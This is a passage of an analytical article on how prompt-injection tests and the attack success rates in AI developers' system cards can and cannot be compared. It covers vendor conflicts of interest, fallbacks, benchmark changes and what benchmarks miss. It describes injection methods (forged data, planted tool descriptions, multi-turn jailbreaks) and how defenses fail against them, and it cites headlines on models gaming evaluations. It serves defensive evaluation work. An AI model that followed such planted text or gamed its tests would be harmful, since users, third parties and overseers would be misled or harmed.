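Tools also differ in how they treat crashed runs. In a sample report from *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, three of five attacks succeeded (60%), and a sixth was left out because of an error. Han and colleagues count a test that times out as a failure by the agent, so if the error had been a timeout, their method would give a success rate of 67%. Counting the error as a successful defense would give 50%. Leaving it out is reasonable if the report mentions the omission, as this one does.

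### When the seller of a defense supplies the test

NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI all have products that their own tools can test. NVIDIA's garak can connect to NeMo Guardrails, a safeguard that NVIDIA also makes. Microsoft (2025) offers a hosted service based on PyRIT inside Foundry, where its customers build agents. OpenAI (2026) plans to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents, so OpenAI would supply the model, the platform and the test.

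A company that sells a safeguard and also provides the test benefits when the test finds enough problems to justify buying the safeguard, and again when the score improves after the customer turns it on. It can get both results honestly by choosing attacks that its safeguard handles well. This is a reason to check the test, but it isn't evidence that any of these companies has slanted one.

When they announced the company's sale, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would stay open source and continue to support models from many providers. Open code helps because outsiders can read the attacks and judges and run them against a competitor's product. But they can't tell from the code which attacks the company decided not to include.

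The shop with the refund agent can protect itself by writing some of its own tests and keeping them private. It can also run the seller's test with the safeguard on and off, then repeat both runs with attacks from someone else. The repeated runs would show whether the safeguard helps only against the seller's attacks, which the seller's report would not show.

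## Can the numbers that AI developers publish be compared?

To choose a model, the shop with the refund agent can look up injection results in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, before testing any itself. In 2026 several of these reports included attack success rates (ASRs). Rates that look alike may not be comparable, because they depend on the attacker, the setting, the safeguards and even on which model answered. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, the ASR of Claude Opus 5 rose almost fivefold between July and September, although the attacker and the scenarios were apparently the same.

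### How injection results entered the cards

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63% at 100 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for rival models went as high as 92%. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, separated the results by setting and by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared it with other developers' disclosures. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had injection scores but didn't divide them by setting or show how they changed over repeated attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

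The gap had barely closed by June. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), with up to 200 attempts per scenario in two of them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

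The tests kept changing too. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic replaced its old Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The new benchmark, also from Gray Swan, uses attacks that people wrote in Gray Swan's public contests. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. Opus 4.5's 33.6% at 10 attempts and Opus 5's 2.0% at 15, from July, come from different benchmarks, so they can't show how much Anthropic's models improved.

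### What OpenAI and Google publish

In August 2026 OpenAI added prompt injection results to its card for GPT-5.6. Direct attacks rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The card also introduced tests that use GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives two main results for indirect injection. Against GPT-Red, the "defender success rate", the share of attacks that fail, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The ASR therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the ASR at 15 attempts fell by a factor of three, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

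Some of the difference arises because one result is for single queries and the other is for 15 attempts. But OpenAI also trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, and a model can learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming equally resistant to others. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI wrote half of the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training, but it describes no such precaution for injection. Gray Swan's benchmark is therefore the better guide to how much Astra improved.

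OpenAI's card gives only an average Gray Swan score across coding, tool use and computer use, so a customer who needs just one of these can't tell how Astra does on it. The score is for a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", but OpenAI doesn't name the safeguards or say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary that more people probably read, calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" and gives no figures.

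Most of the available numbers for Google's models come from other companies. In its September card, Anthropic reports an ASR of 9.2% at 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gray Swan's benchmark, the lowest of any non-Anthropic model in that comparison. The scores for Gemini 4 come from Gray Swan's tracker.

### Three scores for one model

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 1, is the most useful of these reports, partly because it explains what was wrong with some earlier numbers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 1.0% at 15 attempts, while most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%. In coding, an automated attacker called Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and a stronger version succeeded in 56.87%.

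The benchmark is a fixed set of 1,804 attack texts. Shade, also from Gray Swan, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers, and it gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade on those 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones, so it had not adapted to the models under test. A low score may therefore mean only that the newer models resist attacks that worked on the earlier ones.

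Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 scenarios. The ASR against Opus 5 was 2.68% with the older attacker and 90.93% with the stronger one, which succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic doesn't say which models the stronger version trained against, which matters because an attacker is likely to do best against those models.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast, since real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many attempts. That is a fair reason not to expect half of all real attacks to succeed. But the older attacker had the same advantages, so its low scores don't prove that Opus 5 was safe from a skilled opponent. Anthropic plans to make the stronger version its main coding test, so its next coding scores may look much worse than July's even if its models have improved.

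### Which model answered?

Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When one blocks a request, an older model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The classifiers can be very sensitive. In June, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback from the earlier Fable 5, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

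In the test with the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, including every one where the attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself. The 9.26% is therefore almost entirely a score for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 reports the same test without fallbacks, so it can be used to check this explanation. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with extended reasoning on and no injection safeguards.

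| Model | July, no fallbacks | September, with fallbacks | Answered by Opus 4.8 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | None |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 57% |
| Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 0.45% | 9.70% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | – | – |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Sonnet 5 never fell back to another model and its score hardly moved, so the test probably hadn't changed. The other scores rose with the share of requests that went to Opus 4.8, which was by far the easiest of the four to hijack in July. This is strong evidence that fallbacks caused the increase.

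With the stronger attacker, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8, and again all the successful attacks were among them, which implies an ASR of nearly 90% for those requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These may not be a fair sample, because a classifier selected them and may have diverted the most dangerous requests. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 had similar classifiers, and the same attacker succeeded against those models directly. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably harder to hijack in coding than they are, though it is unclear by how much.

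Fallbacks also affected the results of the browser test. With safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, 20 of them after a switch from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. The switch happened in 11% of attempts, and about one in six of those succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the rest.

Customers need the score with fallbacks, because their agents will fall back too, but researchers who want to know whether Anthropic's training works need the score without fallbacks. Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate both, which is unusual.

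The same problem will affect comparisons with Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. But Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.2 does better in a coding test, it may be because it answers more of the requests itself.

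### A settings error

Claude models can reason at length before they act, which Anthropic calls thinking. Where users can switch thinking off, Anthropic's cards give separate scores with and without it. Gray Swan later discovered that its "without thinking" runs of the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because Anthropic's software had begun to turn it on whenever a tester didn't set it explicitly.

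In July, Opus 5's scores for computer use were 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without, so thinking seemed to make little difference. In September, with the correct settings, they were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Fallbacks were also on by then, so the settings error may not explain the whole change. Thinking doesn't always help. Against the stronger Shade attacker, it cut Sonnet 5's ASR from 40.30% to 19.47%, but Opus 5's was higher with thinking (90.93%) than without (84.94%).

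The mistake is easy to make, and readers of the July card could not have noticed it. Anthropic and Gray Swan deserve credit for correcting it publicly. The error affects the July figures for models "without thinking", so anyone who quotes those figures repeats it.

### Why did Opus 5's benchmark score get worse?

In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had an ASR of 2.0% at 15 attempts on Gray Swan's new benchmark, the lowest of any model tested. In September the figure was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios to the original 28 and 670 attacks to the original 1,130, and had switched on fallbacks.

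The new scenarios could account for the whole increase. If Opus 5 still had an ASR of 2.0% on the original 28, it would need an average of 13.5% on the other nine to reach 4.8% overall. That is plausible, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose, from 20.0% in Anthropic's July card to 27.0% in OpenAI's September card, and Anthropic's fallbacks can't have affected an OpenAI model. For Sol, the same arithmetic gives an average of 49% on the new scenarios. (It assumes that the two companies used the same scenarios in September, which is likely but not certain, since OpenAI counts 1,810 attacks and Anthropic 1,804.)

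Anthropic says that fallbacks do not reduce resistance on this benchmark. Its evidence is that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often whether Opus 4.8 answered (one success in 1,653 runs) or Fable 5.1 did (four in 5,471). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one success in 1,653 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.34%. The two groups also contain different tasks: fallbacks happened mostly in coding scenarios, where attacks rarely worked, while most of the successes were in computer use, where fallbacks were uncommon. Opus 4.8 could therefore be less resistant than Fable 5.1 without showing a higher success rate in these results.

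Anthropic could find out why Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September by running the model on the original 28 scenarios with fallbacks on, or on all 37 with fallbacks off. Until then, the rise isn't evidence that Opus 5 became less secure, and the July score isn't a fair baseline for Fable 5.1's 1.0%. That score should be compared with the 4.8%, since both are from September.

### The ranking depends on the test

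The September card lets readers compare four Claude models across several tests. The first row shows ASR at 15 attempts, and the other rows show the share of all attempts that succeeded. All results are with thinking on.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1.0% | 4.8% | – | 6.5% |
| Coding, older Shade | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% | 9.70% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% | 86.87% |
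| Coding, stronger Shade, with probes | 12.80% | 18.21% | 15.76% | 34.09% |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% | 2.50% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% | 6.04% |
| Browser, strongest safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |

Sonnet 5 did best in both coding tests without probes and in the browser test without safeguards. But in July its ASR on Gray Swan's benchmark was 5.9%, worse than Opus 5, Mythos 5 and even Opus 4.8. A buyer would therefore have ranked it last of these four models by the benchmark but first by the browser test.

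Anthropic's probes also change how the models rank. Against the stronger attacker, they cut Fable 5.1's ASR by more than three-quarters and Sonnet 5's by less than a fifth, which moved Fable 5.1 into first place. But with 200 attempts, the attacker broke 36 of 40 scenarios at least once for Fable 5.1 and 35 for Sonnet 5, so by that measure the two are about equally easy to break.

The most relevant row depends on what the buyer uses the model for. The refund agent reads tickets and calls tools, so its owner should care most about tool use, where no attack in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1. A software company should look at the coding rows and check whether its setup includes the probes.

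### Comparing one company with another

The scores that Gray Swan measured for Anthropic and OpenAI in September come closest to a fair comparison between companies. Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 1.0% at 15 attempts and GPT-6 Astra had 8.5%, on almost the same number of attacks from the same contests. Astra was tested with unnamed safeguards on, and Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks but no protection specifically against injection. Those conditions seem more likely to have favored Astra, so Fable 5.1's lead on this benchmark is probably real.

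Anthropic sensibly leaves out models that people attacked in the contests, because many of the attacks were tailored to those models and would make them look worse than the rest. In July, Anthropic had included one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that its result wasn't directly comparable.

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Google models had the lowest injection rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 94.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro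 had the second highest, 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains that the 94.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. If all the attacks were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 17% per attack would produce that figure. Anyone running the model as an agent should assume that a persistent attacker will succeed.

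The differences at the top of the table are too small to matter much. The gap of 0.2 percentage points between the two Gemini models could easily be chance. Gemini's 2.3% in December also doesn't mean that it is weaker than Fable 5.1, which scored 1.0% in September. Anthropic's models trail Gemini 4 on the tracker, so either the newer test is harder for them, the settings differ, or the Claude models in the tracker are less resistant than Fable 5.1 was. We can't tell which from the published scores.

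Gray Swan has business ties with the companies it ranks. It runs private evaluations for AI developers, and many of the numbers in Anthropic's cards come from its attack tool. Dziemian and colleagues' paper on the contest behind the benchmark has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But the tracker's results don't seem to favor Gray Swan's partners. Google, which has no co-author on that paper, came first, and NVIDIA, which helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, came last.

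The tracker is better than the companies' own cards for choosing between companies, because one tester measures every model. But it can't replace the cards, because its single overall rate doesn't show how a model performs in a particular product with that product's safeguards.

### Did Opus 5 solve browser injection?

In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its claim on Anthropic's test of browser agents, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each. The article noted that this result applied only in auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

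The other results in the same test show what produced the zero.

| Model, with thinking | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

Auto mode cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from nearly 30% to zero, and against Opus 4.8 it left only one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. Opus 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8 without auto mode, but its perfect score seems to be due more to auto mode than to the model, since Mythos 5 also reached zero with it.

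The result is still a considerable achievement, because professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, the software always showed them to the agent, and a program checked the outcome. A user of Anthropic's browser agent is far better off with auto mode than without it.

"Solved" is too strong. Zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. More importantly, the attackers may not have had a chance to adapt. Anthropic called the July test adaptive, but in September it dropped that word and explained that it had applied attacks from testing against Opus 4.7 to newer models. If the July attacks came about in the same way, nobody had revised them to get past Opus 5 or auto mode.

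The coding results show how much more often a better attacker can succeed. Opus 5 had an ASR of 0.56% in July's coding test, and two months later the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, or 18.21% with probes on. Fallbacks contributed, but some attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Neither card reports an attack of that strength on the browser agent with auto mode. Anthropic used to run a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5, and the September card reports no bounty results.

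One attack did get past auto mode in the September version of the browser test, which had 110 scenarios. It succeeded against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't fully explain how the September version differs from July's. Without safeguards, the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had an ASR of 29.7% in July and 6.04% in September. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 can't easily explain such a large drop, because Opus 4.8 did no better than that model in July. The scenarios, the attacks or the product must have changed as well.

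The evidence supports the claim that auto mode stops nearly all of a particular set of professional attacks written against an older model, which is narrower than the headline's claim. This result is compatible with OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never go away.

### What a fair comparison needs

To let readers compare a model with its rivals, or with its own predecessor, a card should state:

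- who or what the attacker was, which models it had practiced on, and whether it had seen the test scenarios before
- the number of scenarios and attempts, with successes counted both ways
- the results for each setting, such as coding or browsing
- which safeguards were on, with a second set of results without them
- how often another model answered, and the ASR for each model that did
- whether the model could use extended reasoning
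- which version of the benchmark the testers used
- how many user tasks the agent completed, with and without attacks, and how often its safeguards flagged harmless text
- how much harm the successful attacks would have done

Anthropic's September card covers most of this list, though it includes little about harm outside the browser test. Its injection results, like those in OpenAI's Astra card, don't cover user tasks or false alarms from the probes, so a reader can't tell whether auto mode stops attacks partly by blocking actions that users wanted.

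Developers have to keep updating their tests, because attackers improve and old benchmarks become too easy. But they can run at least one older model, with the same settings, on both the old and new versions of a test. In the coding test, Sonnet 5 happened to provide this comparison. Its score stayed at about 0.3% from July to September, so readers could tell that Opus 5's higher score didn't come from a harder test.

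## What do current tests miss?

A system card could include everything on that list and still mislead a buyer, because its figures cover only the tasks and attacks that the testers chose. Several studies from 2026 examine what testers usually leave out. Better benchmarks could fill some of these gaps, but filling others would require facts about real users and attackers that no laboratory has.

### Text that the agent has to act on

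If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the agent has to get the amount and the payee from the bill rather than from the request. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 41 published defenses, call this a context-dependent task. They judged that 34 of the defenses can't handle such tasks, because they accept only the user's own words as a reason to act. AgentDojo and four other widely used benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that the user spells out in full, which favors these defenses.

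In February 2026 the same team published AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of task:

- using a tool that the user has named
- copying a detail, such as an account number, from a file into the next action
- choosing between two actions according to what a file says
- working something out from the data, such as which price is lowest
- following a document that the user has told the agent to follow

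The researchers tested eight defenses on GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON almost always stopped attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool. They did little against attacks that changed an account number, a condition or a calculation, because in those attacks the agent misused a tool it was allowed to use. Progent also brought clean utility below 30%. It made the agent about a fifth faster, but only because it refused so many tasks early.

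AgentPI was small and its creators did not release it, so Weng and colleagues built a larger benchmark, AgentLure, in May 2026. Four people who each used agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote 40 tasks and attacked each in eight ways, which gave 320 samples. The planted text always relates to the task. On the electricity bill, for example, it adds a service charge payable to another account. MELON had the lowest ASR on AgentLure but blocked a good deal of legitimate work. The table shows how some other defenses did.

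| Defense | Clean utility | ASR | ASR of the most successful attack type | Clean runs with a blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 28.8% | 55.0% | – |
| Telling the model to treat outside text as data | 90.0% | 33.1% | 77.5% | – |
| ToolFilter | 65.0% | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| DRIFT | 80.0% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| ARGUS | 87.5% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

ToolFilter allows only the tools that the user's request seems to need. It can't block the false service charge, because paying the real bill requires the same tool, yet it blocked something in a quarter of the runs without an attack. ARGUS, the researchers' own defense, traces each detail of an action back to the text that supports it and checks whether the trustworthy parts of that text are enough. The difference in clean utility between ARGUS and no defense is two tasks out of only 40.

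The four writers also revised their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS and a record of how it had judged each one. ASR rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%. But the researchers ran the final version of each attack only once, so a more persistent attacker might do better. For attacks that passed from one agent to another, ASR had already risen from 2.5% to 15.0%.

Better benchmarks can close most of this gap, and AgentDyn's open-ended tasks already cover part of it. The next step is to repeat these tests on current models, since both teams used GPT-4o-mini. But a benchmark can't show how often people give agents such open-ended tasks. A company would need its own usage logs to find that out, and if its staff always specify the amount and the payee, it might accept Progent's losses.

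### The same words in a different place

An agent also reads a description of each of its tools, which explains what the tool does and how to call it. Whoever supplies a tool usually writes its description, so a malicious supplier could plant text there. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested whether the location matters by putting the same text in either a tool's output or its description, in 6,830 attempts against 13 models across AgentDojo's four environments. The table gives the average ASR for three of the models.

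| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Most benchmarks place their attacks in tool outputs. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that came through tool outputs, so a test that used only those attacks would have given it a perfect score.

Moving the text also changed which model looked safer in 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 44.9%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank in one test is a very poor predictor of its rank in the other. Some of the reversals involve models with similar scores and could be due to chance, especially since some results rest on only 25 attempts. The differences in the table are much too large to be explained by chance.

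For most models, however, testing only tool outputs understated the risk only slightly. The median model's ASR was 1.4 percentage points higher in its weaker location than in tool outputs. The mean difference was 9.1 points, mainly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

How well a defense works can also depend on where the injected text appears. In a smaller test with three models in the banking environment, repeating the user's request to the model cut ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% when the injected text was in tool outputs. When it was in tool descriptions, ASR went from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld most of the tools stopped every attack in both places, but clean utility fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

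Testers can close this gap with little extra work by reusing their attacks and changing only the location. The study covered two locations and one style of attack, so many others remain to be tested. Testers also need to know which locations a real attacker can reach. For example, a stranger who emails an agent can't rewrite the description of its mail tool. The 74.6% figure matters most to owners who install tools from suppliers they don't know, and only evidence from deployed agents can show how often owners do this.

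### False data without an instruction

Most injection tests plant a command. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised the attacker's text as data that an agent has reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender or the record of a check the agent has already made. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on forged information. For instance, if a user asks it to do whatever a manager's last message says, it might act on a message from a stranger.

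Choi and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, although the planted text need not contain an instruction. The attack differs from an ordinary lie, such as a customer's false report of a missing parcel, because the attacker misleads the agent about where the information came from.

The researchers added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's 935 existing attacks.

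That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The existing attacks use familiar wording that may have been in GPT-5.2's training data, while the new ones were written for particular tasks by people who knew the format in which the agent receives its data. New instruction attacks written with the same care would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

More worryingly, two defenses missed most or all of the data attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 35% of the instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks. Another safeguard uses a language model to check whether each action fits the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and flagged the other 14 for human review, but the stated reason was correct for only one of those 14. An action based on forged data usually does fit the request, so this kind of check is unlikely to catch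 it.

Progent reduced ASR to 22.2% and kept clean utility at 81.4%. Its clean utility was far lower on AgentPI, perhaps partly because AgentPI's tasks depend more on what the agent reads than AgentDojo's do. Only the strictest version of CaMeL stopped every attack, and it cut clean utility from 86.5% to 36.5%.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated attacks of this type on real products, including Claude in Chrome, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged their reports. By default, the coding agents asked the user to approve each command. In one attack, though, the agent based its explanation to the user on the same forged data, so a harmful action looked safe. A test that counts every request for approval as a successful defense would miss this.

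Benchmarks can close much of this gap, and Choi and colleagues have released their attacks for others to use. It is harder to find out whether criminals use the method, because the searches of the open web looked for phrases typical of injections, and a forged record may contain none of them. Companies that run agents could look for cases where the sender an agent reports differs from the one the mail server recorded.

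### Who is harmed, and how badly?

A planted product review can harm people other than the shopping agent's user. It might make the agent disclose the shopper's address, but it might also make the agent cancel an order from a rival seller. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark that records which party an attack harms (the shopper, a seller or the platform).

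StakeBench runs in a simulated online shop. It applies 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories, which gives 264 cases. The researchers ran every case three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 runs in total. Each agent paired one of two browser programs, NanoBrowser or BrowserUse, with one of two models, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent.

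Attacks aimed at shoppers succeeded about half the time but disrupted the shopper's task in only 19% of runs. Many victims would therefore have received what they asked for and had no obvious reason to suspect an attack. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%. Sellers are even less likely to notice an attack, because they never see the agent's log.

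In a small side experiment, researchers added false promotional claims to the photo of one of three packs of Diet Pepsi and changed nothing else. Agents chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. The shopper still gets Diet Pepsi, so a test that only checks whether the purchase went through would find nothing wrong. Benchmarks that use only text injections would not include this attack.

StakeBench measures who is harmed much better than how severely. It counts an unwanted purchase and a leaked address as one successful attack each, and its other two measures record whether the task was disrupted and whether the agent behaved erratically. Its finding that most attacks also harm the platform comes largely from its labels, because the researchers marked every indirect attack on a shopper or seller as harming the platform too.

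A benchmark could add up the money lost in its simulated shop, but the harm to real victims depends on how quickly they notice, whether they get refunds and what someone does with a leaked address. To estimate that harm, researchers need records of complaints, refunds and payment disputes from companies that run shopping agents.

### Laboratory tasks and real products

In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that real applications are more vulnerable than the tasks researchers usually test. They combined 37 applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of presenting them, for a total of 143,745 queries. On Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 32.0% for real applications and 11.9% for laboratory tasks. On the newer GPT-5-mini, it was 28.3% and 6.6%.

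The phrase "37 real-world applications" in the paper's abstract is misleading. Seven of the 37 are standard laboratory tasks, such as detecting spam. The other 30 are system prompts from OpenAI's GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build. The researchers ran these prompts on models without tools and avoided attacking live products. They therefore tested realistic instructions, but not the software and safeguards around them.

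They think the difference arises because real prompts tend to be broader. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time on a spam detector that may answer only "spam" or "not spam", compared with 63% on a chatbot that plays a virtual girlfriend and can talk about anything.

It isn't always clear that a chatbot has done anything wrong by carrying out an injected task. Cui and colleagues counted a success whenever the model responded to the task without refusing, but some of the tasks were simply questions, such as what the capital of Brazil is. The same difficulty arose in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), which tested the attacks known at the time on ten commercial applications and found that they had little effect overall. Two of the applications were chatbots that answered the injected questions, but the researchers decided that answering questions was what those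 products were for.

That result is old and doesn't cover attacks designed for a particular product, or today's agents. But INFUSE's more recent replays in commercial coding agents suggest the same thing. Accepting a wider range of requests may make real products easier to attack than laboratory tasks, while the software around the model may make them harder to attack. The study by Cui and colleagues is good evidence for the first effect but provides none about the second.

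Benchmarks can use realistic system prompts, as this one did, but outsiders can't copy a company's private safeguards. Measuring the effect of those safeguards requires authorized attacks on live products, for example through bug bounties or on test accounts. Developers would also have to publish the number of failed attempts, because a list of discovered flaws doesn't give a success rate.

Cui and colleagues also found that models followed harmless-looking injected tasks far more often than forbidden ones (43.1% versus 10.3% on GPT-5-mini). A model's safety training blocks many forbidden requests, so a test made up of them can make an application look much safer than it is.

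### Attacks over several messages

Many tests allow the attacker only one message. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, compared single messages with whole conversations on 15 closed models. In a conversation, the attacker can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or building up to it gradually. According to Cisco, ASR ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations.

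Some models were much more vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation than to single prompts. The attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and from a few percent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Anthropic's models also started at a few percent and rose to between 11% and 16%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88%, but turning on its reasoning mode cut that roughly in half.

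Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages. Extra turns can't by themselves make an attacker weaker, because the attacker could always begin with the best single message. The two tests must therefore have used attacks of different strength, which may also explain part of the increase in successful attacks on other models.

Cisco's study mostly measures jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. The methods include role-play and ways around a refusal, and the content types with the highest single-message success rates included hate speech and profanity. The results are useful to a company worried about what its chatbot might write, but they provide little evidence about whether an email agent would follow instructions from a stranger, who usually can't see a refusal or reply to it.

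An outsider could spread an indirect attack over time by sending several emails that seem to confirm one another, or by getting text into an agent's long-term memory. AgentLure includes 40 samples in which text planted in memory affects a later task, but the Arena required every attack to work within one turn. Benchmark designers could test these slower attacks by simulating weeks of email and keeping the agent's memory between tasks. They would need data from real inboxes to judge how many messages a stranger can send before a spam filter or the user stops them.

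### Do some tests exaggerate the risk?

Most of these gaps probably make agents look safer than they are. But tests can also make agents look less safe than they are, because test attackers often know the scenario and may get hundreds of attempts, while a stranger who emails an agent has neither advantage.

An experiment in *Who Pays the Price?* suggests how much it helps to know the user's request. The user wanted to buy something, and the researchers varied how closely the injected task matched that request.

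| Injected task | ASR, BrowserUse | ASR, NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a different product of the kind the user wanted | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Buy a product of another kind | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Do something other than buy a product | 5.6% | 27.8% |

An attacker who has to guess what the user wants will often end up in the lower rows. Cui and colleagues found something similar when they tested an automated attack that optimizes its wording, without giving it the application's task. On Llama 3, it ranked only tenth of 21 methods.

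An attack's success rate also depends on where the agent starts. One type of attack on BrowserUse succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent began on the shop's homepage and 97.2% of the time when it began at the planted text. The agent seems to have often failed before reaching the attack when it started from the homepage. InjecAgent and the Arena both begin partway through a job, so their scores leave out these early failures. The researchers treat the lower rate as a minimum for more capable agents, which will get lost less often.

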